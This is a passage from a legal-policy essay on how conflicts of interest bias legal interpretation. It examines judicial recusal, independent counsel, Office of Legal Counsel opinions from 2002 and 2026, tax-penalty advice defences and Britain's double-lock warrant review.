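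But the survey could not give people all the facts that a court would have. One question, based on a Scottish case, concerned a judge who was hearing a Palestinian activist's asylum claim and belonged to a Jewish cultural association whose members had criticised Palestinian activists. At first 61% of British respondents wanted to disqualify her. After those respondents learned there was no evidence that she shared the members' views, nearly four in ten changed their answer or became unsure. A better-informed public might therefore agree with the courts more often. AUSPUBLAW also warns against replacing the legal test with public opinion, which can be fickle.

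The survey shows that a view the Court of Appeal called unthinkable is the majority view, though it does not prove that the courts are wrong about any of these judges. Legal knowledge might explain the gap, or judges might trust one another more than outsiders do. A pilot study, *Examining the Foundations of the Law of Judicial Bias* (2025), has put real recusal cases to lawyers, judges and law students, and a full version might help to distinguish between these explanations.

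### Another judge, a panel or an automatic rule

A court could send the challenge to another judge. A minority of American states do this, and some of the others let the challenged judge check only whether the complaint is legally adequate. Buhai gives an example from Jena, Louisiana, where a judge had called six black teenagers awaiting trial "troublemakers" and "a violent bunch". The judge insisted that he could be impartial, but another judge disqualified him.

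Having a second judge decide on recusal means the first doesn't have to assess her own motives, but the second may still be biased towards a fellow judge. Higgins and Levy warn that people tend to judge members of their own group kindly, and cite an experiment with more than 100 Minnesota judges. The judges' median award against a polluting business was $1 million when the business was from Minnesota and $1.75 million when it was from Wisconsin. This shows favouritism between litigants, so we can only guess how far it extends to fellow judges.

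A panel reduces the influence of any single friend or enemy. Michigan's supreme court adopted a version of this in 2009, when it allowed the other justices to review a colleague's refusal to withdraw. But those justices have to keep working with the colleague afterwards. They may go easy on her or use the power in a quarrel, and the justices in *Caperton* were already quarrelling in public. Judges from a different court would be a better choice.

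Automatic triggers avoid the need to assess the judge, but they can give the wrong result. Australia's High Court abandoned the automatic rule for financial interests because it could disqualify a judge for a trivial direct holding and miss a large indirect one. English courts kept the rule but exempted trivial interests, which brings back a little discretion. Higgins and Levy argue that deciding when a judge should withdraw involves no technical legal reasoning. They therefore want a public policy process to draw up a code, using psychological research and reliable surveys, and leave only borderline cases to a separate procedure.

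Marbes (2015), in *Reshaping Recusal Procedures*, would bar the challenged judge from deciding the recusal motion or, failing that, give the losing party a prompt review that starts afresh. She would also require judges to disclose their interests and to publish reasons whenever they refuse to withdraw. Critics usually object that litigants would use such a system to shop for a friendlier judge and that it would waste courts' time, but Marbes expects judge shopping to decrease and thinks the benefits outweigh the burden.

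These remedies work better together. An automatic recusal rule for shares and earlier involvement would settle the clear cases with little effort, and a judge from another court could decide the rest. Both remedies depend on disclosure, since neither works if nobody knows about the stake. Buhai's figures on shareholdings suggest that someone other than the judge should also check the list.

### Vermeule's objection

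Vermeule calls the maxim that no one may judge their own cause a misleading half-truth. He argues that impartiality is one good among several and need not come first. Replacing an interested decision-maker takes money and time, and it can also sacrifice expertise, independence or the capacity to act.

Recusal reduces expertise because people with a stake in a question have the most reason to learn about it. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate doctors and then judge the charges itself, partly because separating the two jobs everywhere would have disrupted too much of modern government. Vermeule finds a similar argument behind the practice of letting judges rule on their own recusal, namely that a second judge would not know the background of the case.

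His main example of independence is congressional pay. At the 1787 Constitutional Convention, James Madison thought it "indecent" for legislators to set their own salaries. But he also opposed letting the state governments pay them, because whoever paid the legislators could control them. The convention accepted the risk of self-dealing and let Congress set its own pay by statute.

He illustrates the capacity to act with the president's power to pardon, which extends to the president's friends, family and advisers. Requiring someone else to approve each pardon would prevent some abuses but also delay useful pardons. Alexander Hamilton defended the power in 1788 partly because a well-timed offer of pardon might end a rebellion, and a legislature might take too long to make one.

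Vermeule adds that an impartial replacement may not exist. If federal courts could not decide the limits of their own powers, state courts would decide the limits of theirs. Many reformers want independent commissions to draw electoral districts, but politicians have to create the commissions and can interfere with them afterwards. In 2011, Arizona's governor and state senate dismissed the chair of the state's commission.

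He is right that the maxim cannot settle such questions alone. He proposes asking whether a conflict can be avoided and, if so, whether the benefits of avoiding it outweigh the drawbacks. But an ordinary recusal easily passes that test. Most of his examples concern the permanent powers of institutions, while a recusal moves one case, or one preliminary question, to a colleague who already does the same work.

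The argument from expertise is also weak for the recusal decision itself. The relevant facts are usually few, such as a payment, a friendship or an earlier job, and the judge can write them down for someone else to assess. Her private knowledge is mostly of how fair she feels, which research on the bias blind spot suggests is poor evidence. Her knowledge of the case is a better reason not to disqualify her too readily than to let her decide her own recusal. American law takes account of this knowledge by generally not treating opinions that a judge forms from the evidence during the proceedings as grounds for disqualification.

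Vermeule's comparison with amateur tennis also supports the case for recusal. In the early rounds of local tournaments, players call their own lines because referees cost too much. He explains that this works tolerably because each player makes calls that affect the other and has a reason to keep the peace, although self-serving calls become more common as the match goes on. A compliance officer lacks this check because there is no opponent who could respond to a bad interpretation.

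Outside the courts, his point about expertise is harder to answer. The people who best understand a technical rule often work for the company that has to follow it, and excluding them could produce a worse reading. It would be better to keep them as advisers and take away their final say.

### A stake that every judge shares

In *United States v. Will* (1980), federal judges sued because Congress had passed laws in four successive years to stop or reverse rises in their pay. The Constitution forbids reducing a federal judge's pay while the judge is in office. Every federal judge, including every Supreme Court justice, stood to gain if the claim succeeded, so the list in section 455 would have disqualified them all.

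The Court heard the case under the rule of necessity, which allows a disqualified judge to decide when nobody else can, and held that Congress had not meant section 455 to abolish that rule. It then ruled for the judges on the two years in which the rise had taken effect before Congress acted, and against them on the other two. The justices' willingness to rule against their own interest is reassuring, but the split result does not prove that they were impartial, because a disinterested court might have given the judges nothing.

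Vermeule doubts that the rule is necessary, since a court could decline to hear the case. Federal courts decline cases for many other reasons, and he sees no obvious merit in guaranteeing judges a hearing that is bound to favour them. But if the courts had refused, Congress would have had the last word on whether its own pay cuts were lawful, so either interpreter would have had an interest in the answer. Vermeule accepts that there is at least a plausible argument for the judges, that protecting their pay also protects the public, because politicians could otherwise punish judges for unwelcome rulings.

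Sometimes a stake only appears universal. In 1925 all three justices of the Texas Supreme Court belonged to Woodmen of the World, a fraternal insurance society with a case before them, and so did many of the lawyers who might have replaced them. The society did not admit women, so the governor appointed a special court of three women lawyers, who ruled in the society's favour. In *Will*, every federal judge had a stake by virtue of the office, so a search for a disinterested one would have failed.

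Other stakes are universal because everyone is on one side or the other. A judge in her sixties may sympathise with a claimant her own age who alleges age discrimination, but replacing her with a younger judge might just reverse the bias. When Higgins and Levy asked British respondents about this situation, 45% thought the older judge as well placed as a younger one, while 22% thought she might be biased. In their earlier article, Higgins and Levy suggest that the rule of necessity could extend to risks of this kind. That would at least be more candid than *Locabail*, where the Court of Appeal said it could not conceive of an objection based on a judge's age.

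Recusal only helps if someone without the same stake is available to decide instead. If no one is, the law can sometimes change the stake rather than the decision-maker. Members of Congress still vote on their own salaries, but since 1992 the Twenty-Seventh Amendment has delayed any change until after the next election, so members who vote for a raise may have left office before it takes effect. Vermeule questions how much this restrains them, because most members who run for re-election win.

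## Independent counsel for legal questions

Company directors and presidents can rarely hand their decisions to someone else, as a recused judge does, but they can hand a legal question to an independent counsel, who answers it in place of the beneficiary's own lawyer. "Independent counsel" was also the title, from 1978 to 1999, of American prosecutors who applied the law to high officials in cases that those officials and their allies would otherwise have controlled. If independence leaves such a prosecutor unchecked, it matters more than with an adviser who only answers a question, because a prosecutor can ruin someone without ever bringing a charge.

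### Directors who want their costs paid

Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, allows a company to cover a director's legal costs, and often her fines and settlements, when someone sues or prosecutes her over her work. The company may pay only if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed that she was serving its interests, or at least not opposing them. In a criminal case, she must also have had no reasonable cause to think her conduct unlawful. Her fellow directors are the obvious people to decide whether she met this standard, but they may be defendants in the same lawsuit.

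Section 145(d) of the Delaware General Corporation Law lists who may decide when the person is still a director or officer. The shareholders may decide, or the directors who are not parties to the lawsuit may, by majority vote or through a committee. If every director is a party, or if the uninvolved directors prefer it, "independent legal counsel in a written opinion" may decide instead.

This gives the lawyer more power than most advisers have. A client normally hears a lawyer's view and then decides, but here the lawyer's finding determines whether the director qualifies. The statute also fixes the question in advance, so the director cannot replace it with an easier one.

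The weak point is the choice of lawyer. The statute does not define "independent" or specify who picks the lawyer when every director is a defendant, so the people hiring her may all be seeking payment. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many other states follow, expressly lets interested directors take part in the choice when too few others remain. Its official commentary recommends a lawyer who has never worked for the people seeking payment and has never been the company's regular counsel. Even such a lawyer may hope for the company's business in future.

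Rules about pay would probably not be enough to keep a lawyer impartial, since the agents in Moore's experiment leaned towards their principals even on a flat fee. But those agents represented a side, while a lawyer's job under section 145(d) is to decide. This difference in role may protect her impartiality more than the source of her fee does.

### A prosecutor whom the president cannot direct

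In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate burglary and its cover-up. Congress responded with the Ethics in Government Act of 1978. Under the act, the attorney general still made the first inquiry when he received evidence against a high official. Unless he found no reasonable grounds to go further, he had to ask a panel of three federal judges to appoint an independent counsel. The judges chose the counsel and defined what she could investigate. The attorney general could dismiss her only for a reason listed in the statute, such as "good cause".

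The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement by seven votes to one in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). Theodore Olson had headed the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the president on the law. Alexia Morrison, an independent counsel, was investigating whether he had given Congress false testimony about a dispute over environmental documents. Olson argued that prosecution belongs to the executive and that Congress could not put it beyond the president's control. Chief Justice William Rehnquist answered that Morrison had a limited task and that the attorney general's power to dismiss her for good cause left the executive enough control.

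Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that the Constitution gives the president all of the executive power, so Congress may not give any of it to someone he cannot direct. He also argued that independence removes restraint. An ordinary prosecutor has many cases and a limited staff, and must decide whether each suspect is worth the effort. If prosecutors go too far, voters can blame the president who appointed them. An independent counsel has one suspect and a staff hired to pursue him, with "nothing else to do but to investigate you", as Scalia put it. The judges might also pick someone hostile to the administration, and voters could do nothing about it.

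Scalia thought the statute replaced one stake with another. An attorney general benefits if his colleague turns out to be innocent, while a lawyer assigned to investigate one person may feel her work was pointless unless she finds a crime. The experiments on role-induced bias partly support his view.

The record is more mixed than his warning suggests. Morrison closed her investigation without charging Olson, and the first two prosecutors under the Act charged nobody after looking into allegations of drug use by aides to President Jimmy Carter. But Kenneth Starr began in 1994 with a land deal in Arkansas and ended by reporting to Congress on President Bill Clinton's testimony about an affair. The attorney general and the judges had agreed to widen his mandate, so he was not solely at fault. Starr later testified against renewing the statute, and Congress let it expire in June 1999. The Justice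 Department replaced it with regulations under which the attorney general appoints and can dismiss a special counsel.

### The parts of independence

Checking whether a lawyer thinks independently is much harder than finding out who appoints, pays and removes her, who frames the question, who supplies the facts, and who sees the answer.

The first of these is familiar from the rules on judges, but the others can make it ineffective. Suppose Safeco had consulted a law professor with no ties to the insurance industry. She would have been independent whatever the company asked, but her answer could have depended on the question. She might well have said no if asked whether a customer's first premium can be an "increase" in ordinary English, and she might have said yes if asked whether a customer who pays more because of her credit score has suffered an increase.

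A lawyer who hears only the client's account can likewise give an honest opinion based on false information. If only the client sees the opinion, nobody else can point out a mistake, and the client can hide an unwelcome answer.

| | Counsel under section 145(d) | Independent counsel, 1978–1999 | Office of Legal Counsel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Uninvolved directors, if there are any | Three judges | The president, with the Senate's consent |
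| Who pays | The company | The federal government | The federal government |
| Who removes | The company | The attorney general, for listed reasons | The president, at will |
| Who frames the question | The legislature | The attorney general and the judges | Usually the White House or an agency |
| Who supplies the facts | Mostly the company and the director | The counsel's own investigators | Mostly whoever asked |
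| Who sees the answer | The company, and a court if someone sues | The judges, and often the public | Whoever asked, and the public if the office publishes |

By these measures, the Office of Legal Counsel is not independent counsel. The president can dismiss its head at will and often benefits from its advice. Yet federal agencies treat its opinions as binding "as a matter of custom", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*, and a 2025 presidential order went further, making the attorney general's legal opinions controlling. Many of the questions never reach a court, so the office's answer is often final. Two of its opinions, written 24 years apart, show what can go wrong with each part.

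### The interrogation memo of 2002

In the summer of 2002 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was holding Abu Zubaydah, whom it believed to be a senior al-Qaeda figure. It wanted to use harsh methods on him, including waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on the prisoner's face to make him feel he is drowning. Federal law makes torture abroad a crime and defines it as an act intended to cause "severe" pain or suffering. The interrogators wanted assurance that nobody would prosecute them.

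On August 1, Jay Bybee, the head of the office, signed a memo to the White House counsel that his deputy John Yoo had largely drafted. They concluded that physical pain is severe only if it is as intense as the pain that accompanies organ failure or death. They took this idea from laws on medical benefits, which mention severe pain as one sign of an emergency but were never meant to define it. Bybee and Yoo also argued that the ban on torture could not constitutionally restrict interrogations that the president ordered as commander in chief. They did not mention *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the leading case on presidents who act against the will of Congress, in which the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War.

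In a second memo of the same date, the office approved particular techniques based on what the CIA had told it about Zubaydah and how interrogators would treat him. The Senate intelligence committee concluded in 2014 that the CIA had repeatedly given the Justice Department inaccurate information, which would have been a problem for even a completely impartial lawyer.

The memo stayed secret until newspapers obtained it in June 2004. Jack Goldsmith, whom President George W. Bush had appointed to head the office in 2003, withdrew it that month. He had already told the Defense Department in December 2003 to stop relying on a similar memo about military interrogations. His successor, Daniel Levin, signed a replacement in December 2004 that dropped the comparison with organ failure.

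The correction therefore came from inside the office, and from another Bush appointee, which counts in the office's favour. But it took almost two years and changed the reasoning more than the practice. Levin wrote in a footnote that the office's earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would be the same under the new standard, and in 2005 the office approved waterboarding again.

Investigators in the Justice Department later found that Yoo and Bybee had committed professional misconduct. David Margolis, a senior career official, overruled them in 2010 and concluded that the two lawyers had shown poor judgment. He feared that Yoo had written his "extreme, although sincerely held, views of executive power" into advice for a client. If Margolis was right, Yoo's reasoning was sincere, and a rule against bad faith would not have stopped the memo, which had very serious consequences.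 The memo also shows why appointment matters even when nobody puts pressure on the lawyer, because a White House that appoints people who already favour strong presidential power does not need to tell them what to write.

### The Presidential Records Act opinion of 2026

The Presidential Records Act of 1978 makes a president's official records public property. He must preserve them while in office, and they go to the National Archives when he leaves. Congress passed the Act because Nixon had tried to keep control of his papers and tapes and had arranged for some of them to be destroyed.

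On April 1, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* that the whole Act is unconstitutional. *Justice Dept. says the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional*, in The Spokesman-Review, reports that the office's head, T. Elliot Gaiser, an appointee of President Donald Trump, signed the opinion and advised that the president "need not further comply with its dictates".

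Trump had an unusually direct stake in the answer. After his first term, special counsel Jack Smith charged him with keeping classified documents at Mar-a-Lago, his Florida home, and obstructing their return. A judge dismissed the case because she found Smith's appointment unlawful, and the department dropped it after Trump won re-election. Law & Crime's *DOJ waits 26 pages to reveal Mar-a-Lago rationale behind memo* points to a passage in which the office complained of attempts to hold "a former President" criminally liable for his handling of presidential records. Todd Blanche, who became acting attorney general just after the opinion came out, had been one of Trump's defence lawyers in that case and invoked the Records Act on his behalf.

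#### An abstract question

The White House counsel, David Warrington, asked the Office of Legal Counsel only whether the Presidential Records Act was constitutional. Marty Lederman, a former deputy head of the office, explained to Goldsmith in *Who Owns Presidential Records?* that officials ordinarily propose an action and ask whether it would be lawful. This opinion gave no reason for the question, which reminded Lederman of some of the Bush-era torture opinions, though he acknowledged that the White House might have been more specific in private. The two also discussed the Mar-a-Lago prosecution as a possible motive.

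The question was broad, and Shaub (2026) notes in *A New Low?* that an answer covering the entire Act also removes the duties of the archivist, who holds the records of earlier presidents. A narrower question, such as whether staff may delete duplicate text messages, would have left most of the Act unaffected. Shaub once worked in the office and received its best-practices memo when he started. The memo tells lawyers to avoid abstract questions, give great weight to the office's past opinions, and appraise the law honestly even if the result constrains the administration. He thinks the 2026 opinion went against all of this advice.

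#### The reasoning and its critics

The office's two main arguments were that none of Congress's powers supports the Act, and that the Act intrudes on the president's independence by burdening his staff and discouraging candid advice. For nearly two centuries presidents had treated their papers as their own, and Congress had bargained for them or bought them.

The main obstacle was *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services*, a 1977 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld an earlier law that took control of Nixon's records. The office replied that the earlier law dealt with one disgraced president and an urgent risk of destruction, whereas the 1978 Act covers every president permanently. It also argued that the decision was wrong, and dismissed the Court's approach as belonging to an "ancien regime". In a footnote, it acknowledged that one of its lawyers had told Congress in 1978 that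 it could legislate to preserve presidential papers, but said this advice "has not withstood the test of time".

Shaub's most damaging criticism is that the office's 52-page opinion never mentioned the Constitution's Property Clause, which lets Congress make rules about property belonging to the United States. The Justice Department had relied on the clause when defending the earlier law in the 1970s, and the commission whose work led to the 1978 Act began its legal analysis with it. Shaub concludes that the office either rushed the opinion or shaped it to reach the result the White House wanted.

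Motivated reasoning, as Kunda describes it, could explain the omission, but so could haste. The department did discuss the clause in its court filings, once it faced opponents who were certain to raise it.

Shaub also objects that most of the historical examples involve presidents who refused to show papers to Congress, while the Act mainly requires presidents to preserve them. Christopher Fonzone, a former head of the office, wrote in Just Security that presidents control their records while in office and can still claim every privilege they had before. When they leave office, the records pass to the archivist, who is also an executive official.

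The office supplied little evidence for the burden it described and relied heavily on its own earlier opinions about aides who testify before Congress. According to American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026), 25 former national security officials have since denied in briefs to the appeals court that the Act discourages candid advice, and seven former leaders of the National Archives described compliance as largely routine. American Oversight is one of the groups suing, but the officials had served presidents of both parties.

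#### The defence

The opinion's defenders make some good points. Nixon never argued in 1977 that Congress lacked the power to pass the law, as Lederman also notes, so the Court did not squarely decide that question. Even the Property Clause is not conclusive. Shaub accepts that it does not explain what makes something government property, and Goldsmith has raised arguments for reading it narrowly.

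Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer who worked in the Justice Department under Bush, sees the Act as one of several overbroad laws that Congress passed after Watergate. In KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026), he objects to the provisions that give Congress access to the records and presume the public will eventually see them. But he thinks Congress could probably pass a "thoughtful" law on preserving records. His position is more moderate than the office's, which struck down every provision.

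Edney adds that the administration wants the question to reach the Supreme Court while its own lawyers can argue it. That is a reasonable goal for a litigator, but it is harder to reconcile with the office's role as adviser. An adviser should say which argument is better, while an opinion written to start a test case only needs a respectable argument.

#### In court

The day after the opinion, Warrington gave White House staff new guidance on records. Four days later the American Historical Association and American Oversight sued, and other groups followed. On May 20, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, a Bush appointee, ruled for them in *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026).

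Bates held that the Act is probably constitutional because Congress may declare future presidential records federal property and regulate them, and may pass laws that help the executive branch work honestly and efficiently. He doubted that the burden was excessive, because presidents had complied for almost 50 years and Warrington's guidance imposed many of the same duties. But the guidance was weaker in some respects. It told staff to keep text messages only if they were the sole record of a decision or contained unique information, and it did not mention the Act's procedure for disposing of records.

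Bates wrote that the office had mentioned neither of the powers on which he relied. He was right that it had not mentioned the Property Clause. But his criticism was slightly unfair, since the office did argue, in two paragraphs by Shaub's count, that the Act was not "necessary and proper" because it restricts the president rather than helping him.

His order was temporary, pending a full decision. It took effect on May 26 and covered senior aides and White House employees, but not Trump or Vice President JD Vance, CBS News reports. The Justice Department appealed, and at the hearing on October 16 the appeal judges pressed the government's lawyer to say where the president's power over his own work documents would end, according to *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* (Foretek, 2026). News reports up to early December 2026 mentioned no ruling.

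The 2002 interrogation memo stayed secret for 22 months. The office published its later records opinion, critics found the missing clause within weeks, and a judge blocked the new policy in less than two months. Publication greatly shortened the time in which a bad reading could do harm, though it did not make the opinion better.

However, publication may not be enough when nobody can sue. Bates thought the groups probably could not challenge the opinion itself, because it did not order any agency to act. They could challenge the guidance that Warrington based on it, and they had standing because they regularly request presidential records. Few people could show a comparable injury from a secret interrogation or a military strike.

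### The case for an adviser on the inside

If the president's legal advice came from outside the government, as these episodes might suggest it should, the lawyer might learn about a plan too late, or never. Shaub recalls that the office advised on the Records Act confidentially and informally as well as in published opinions, including during Trump's first term. Before committing themselves, officials are more likely to take a half-formed question to a trusted colleague than to someone who might publish it or testify about it.

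An inside office also accumulates precedent. When Shaub worked there, a career employee was building a searchable database of its past documents. Past opinions can restrain a new appointee, since he has to explain why he disagrees with them. Gaiser's office at least had to discuss the 1978 testimony, even if only in a footnote.

A president may also take an insider's refusal more seriously. In March 2004, Goldsmith concluded that he could not support part of a secret surveillance programme. The White House renewed the programme without the Justice Department's approval, but Bush changed it after senior officials, including the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation, prepared to resign. An outside lawyer's resignation would have hurt him much less. The Office of Legal Counsel had also refused a president before. On August 5, 1974, four days before Nixon left office, its acting head,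 Mary Lawton, wrote that a president cannot pardon himself because no one may be a judge in his own case.

A president who appoints the lawyers is probably more likely to get the answer he wants, though he is not guaranteed it. In 1978, the office supported the constitutionality of a records bill that Carter also supported. In 2026, the president wanted to be free of the resulting law, and the office found that he did not have to follow it. Two cases are weak evidence, and the lawyers may have sincerely believed their conclusions both times.

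The argument that the Office of Legal Counsel's advice is heeded also has a limit, because the president can ignore it, as Barack Obama did in 2011 over military operations in Libya. The office has influence because presidents are in the habit of following its advice and overruling it is embarrassing. If its opinions come to look like advocacy, a president loses little by rejecting them, and officials who rely on them are less protected from later critics.

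### Proposals for reform

After the interrogation memo became public, nineteen former lawyers of the office published principles for it in December 2004. The principles called on the office to give its best view of the law even when that view was unwelcome, to consult other agencies, and to publish its opinions promptly unless there was a strong reason for secrecy. The office's own best-practices memos adopted much of this. Such principles are weak because the people who are supposed to follow them also decide whether they have done so, as the 2026 opinion shows.

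Bills in Congress, including the DOJ OLC Transparency Act of 2022, would have required the Office of Legal Counsel to publish its opinions, with exceptions for classified material. This requirement would help most with opinions that contain no secrets, such as the one on records. It would have done less about the interrogation memo unless someone outside the executive branch could read the classified version. One objection is that officials would ask for advice orally so that there would be nothing to publish. Congress could reduce that incentive by giving legal protection only to people who relied on a written opinion.

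The office could also make each opinion easier to check by stating what the official proposes to do, listing the facts and who supplied them, and answering the strongest contrary argument the government itself has made in the past. Having to answer that argument would have forced Gaiser to deal with the Property Clause. These steps would limit how far the person asking can shape the answer, though they would not make the lawyer independent. A reader could also see at once whether the office had followed them.

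Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar, proposed a much larger change in *The Decline and Fall of the American Republic* (2010). He would create a tribunal inside the executive branch to rule on the legality of presidential action. Its nine judges would serve staggered twelve-year terms, so no single president could appoint all nine, and no president could dismiss a judge for an unwelcome ruling. Presidents would still need confidential advice from their own lawyers, but the tribunal would make the final legal decision within the executive branch.

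The tribunal would depend on the president's inability to remove its members, the feature Scalia attacked in *Morrison*. The Supreme Court has since moved towards his view. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it treated *Morrison* as a narrow exception for lesser officials with limited duties. That exception would be hard to apply to judges who could rule on the president's most important decisions.

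## Second-opinion requirements

A client can usually ignore an independent counsel's advice. Under a second-opinion requirement, the client either cannot act on its own reading of the law without another reader's agreement or takes a greater risk by doing so. Britain uses the stricter version for surveillance warrants, which a judge must normally approve before the government can act on them. American tax law uses a milder version, under which taxpayers may claim whatever they believe the law allows, and a qualified adviser's agreement can protect them from a penalty if they are wrong.

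### Advice as a defence to tax penalties

Anyone who fills in an American tax return has to interpret the tax code, and she gains from a generous reading. If she underpays through negligence, or by a large enough amount, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can add a penalty of 20% of the shortfall. She can avoid the penalty by showing that she had reasonable cause and acted in good faith, often by showing that a professional told her that her reading was sound. Under the Treasury's regulation, professional advice does not necessarily prove good faith (reproduced in GPO, 2010). The most important factor is generally how hard she tried to work out what she owed.

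The leading case is *Neonatology Assocs., P.A. v. Comm'r*, decided by the Tax Court in 2000. Doctors' medical practices had deducted payments to benefit plans that bought life insurance at far above the usual price, and the excess built up value that the doctors could later collect. Judge David Laro decided three test cases whose outcome would also bind the parties in 19 others. He treated the excess as a disguised payment to the practices' owners. The doctors argued that they had relied on professional advice.

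Laro's answer became the standard test. *IRS Tax Penalties and the Tax Professional Reliance Defense*, a page from the law firm Freeman Law, sets it out in three parts. The adviser must be a competent professional with enough expertise, the taxpayer must have given the adviser the necessary and accurate information, and the taxpayer must actually have relied in good faith on the adviser's judgment. The doctors failed the test because they had listened largely to the insurance agents selling them the plans, who were not tax experts. The appeal judges upheld the penalties in a 2002 decision, which Tax Notes reproduces.

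None of the three parts expressly mentions an adviser's stake, but later decisions do. The U.S. Tax Court's *Michael S. Oros v. Commissioner* (2012) restates the rule that reliance may be unreasonable when the adviser is an insider or a promoter, or has an inherent conflict of interest that the taxpayer should have known about. The case summaries in Syfert's *106 LTD., David Palmlund, Tax Matters Partner v. Comm'r* show courts applying the term "promoter" to anyone who helped structure the transaction.

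Congress added a stricter version to section 6664(d) of the tax code in October 2004, according to a note on GovInfo, the government's document service. It applies to "reportable transactions", types of deal that taxpayers must report to the IRS because people often use them to avoid tax. PolicyRisk's *Internal Revenue Code* summarises the conditions. The taxpayer must disclose the facts, have substantial legal authority, and reasonably believe that her position is more likely right than wrong. The text on OpenJurist limits that belief to the legal merits, so she may not count the chance that nobody will audit her.

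The section also bars anyone who helps to organise, manage, promote or sell the deal from supplying the protective opinion. The text in Justia's *Internal Revenue Code* likewise bars advisers whom such a person pays, or whose fee depends on the tax benefits surviving. An opinion from an acceptable adviser still fails if it rests on unreasonable assumptions or relies too readily on the taxpayer's own account.

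These rules can be hard on sincere people. According to the Federal Register (2003), when the Treasury proposed denying the advice defence to taxpayers who hid a reportable transaction, three commentators objected that this would catch people who had honestly relied on their advisers. The Treasury softened its rule, but the next year Congress made disclosure a condition of the defence. Since 2010, under I.R.C. § 6664, no opinion has protected a taxpayer whose transaction a court finds to lack economic substance. The commentators had a fair point about blame, but excusing every honest taxpayer would do nothing about sincere motivated reasoning.

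Taxpayers still choose their own advisers. In the U.S. Tax Court's *Derek W. Somogyi v. Commissioner* (2014), a man described a promoter's plan to his accountant, who refused to carry it out because it was "very aggressive". He went ahead with the promoter and did not show the resulting returns to her or any other tax professional. The court learned of her refusal because the case reached trial. Taxpayers who plead reliance on advice usually have to reveal their other advice on the same question, but if the IRS never challenges the return, nobody learns that another adviser refused.

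### The double lock on surveillance warrants

British ministers cannot choose who reviews their decisions to issue interception warrants. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister who wants to let an agency intercept someone's calls first decides that a warrant is justified. A Judicial Commissioner, who must be a current or former senior judge, then reviews that decision, and the minister normally cannot issue the warrant without the commissioner's approval. Officials call this the "double lock".

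Under section 23, in *Part 2 Lawful interception of communications*, the commissioner reviews whether the warrant is necessary on one of the permitted grounds, such as national security, and whether the surveillance is proportionate to its aim. She must apply the principles a court would use on judicial review, the procedure for challenging official decisions. The court ordinarily asks whether the official acted lawfully and reasonably, and it can uphold a decision it would not have made itself, although it examines decisions more closely when human rights are at stake. Critics of the bill thought this standard too deferential. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2016) therefore also requires the commissioner to consider both matters with "a sufficient degree of care" to meet her duties on privacy.

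A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons. The minister may then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the body, to decide. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* provides for this in cases of equipment interference, the official term for hacking phones and computers. The minister cannot try the other commissioners one by one, but the agency can improve its application and submit it again.

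The requirement for a commissioner's approval is weaker in urgent cases. Under section 24 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a minister may issue the warrant first and inform a commissioner afterwards. The commissioner then has three working days to decide whether to approve it. If the commissioner refuses, the surveillance must stop, but anything the agency has already done under the warrant stays lawful under the Act.

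### Thirteen refusals

In 2024 the commissioners considered 3,059 targeted interception warrants and approved all but one. They refused eight of 3,036 targeted equipment interference warrants and approved the rest. Across all their work they refused 13 applications, according to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), which the commissioner's own office (IPCO) compiles.

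One explanation for the low number of refusals is deterrence. Agencies know that a judge will read every application, so they drop the weak ones and prepare the rest carefully. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) similarly attributed the low number to careful applicants and rigorous commissioners. But IPCO has a stake in that answer, because the alternative is that its commissioners defer too much. A commissioner who receives thousands of competent applications from people she respects, and never hears from the person under surveillance, may come to expect to agree.

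Both explanations predict an approval rate close to 100%, so the rate is not evidence for one over the other. The number of requests for clarification helps a little. In 2024 the commissioners asked for clarification in 93 cases, about seven times the number they refused, and in most of those cases the applicant supplied enough information or revised the application. That makes pure rubber-stamping unlikely. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* also describes a commissioner rejecting the renewal of an MI5 warrant that was producing no data, which suggests attention to substance.

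Ministers also refused warrants before the double lock existed. The Interception of Communications Commissioner (2016), an earlier watchdog, reported that in one year ministers refused six interception warrants, and they or their senior officials asked for more information 64 times. The comparison with judges shows that a second reader's refusal rate depends heavily on what the first reader has already removed. It does not show that ministers were stricter, since they saw the applications first and the figures mix new warrants with renewals and modifications.

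Published reasons would be better evidence than totals. The Canadian Press (2026) reports that Canada's intelligence commissioner, who reviews whether ministers' conclusions are reasonable, received 14 authorisations in 2025, approved 13 and partly approved one. He says his decisions effectively create a public record of his concerns and the agencies' responses. British secrecy rules would make publishing reasons harder for individual warrants. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) could instead give commissioners a few deliberately defective applications each year and publish how many they catch.

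The Home Secretary, who signs many of the warrants, also sets IPCO's budget and cut it by about 4% for 2025/26. IPCO is still willing to embarrass the agencies. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) reports that IPCO said it was "very concerned" about lost equipment at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. But criticising poor record-keeping in public is easier than refusing a warrant that officials say will prevent an attack.

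### Libya and opinion shopping

Opinion shopping means asking several advisers and relying on the one who gives the wanted answer. The usual example at the highest level of government is Barack Obama's decision to continue military operations in Libya in 2011, although he did not justify it by citing a single friendly lawyer.

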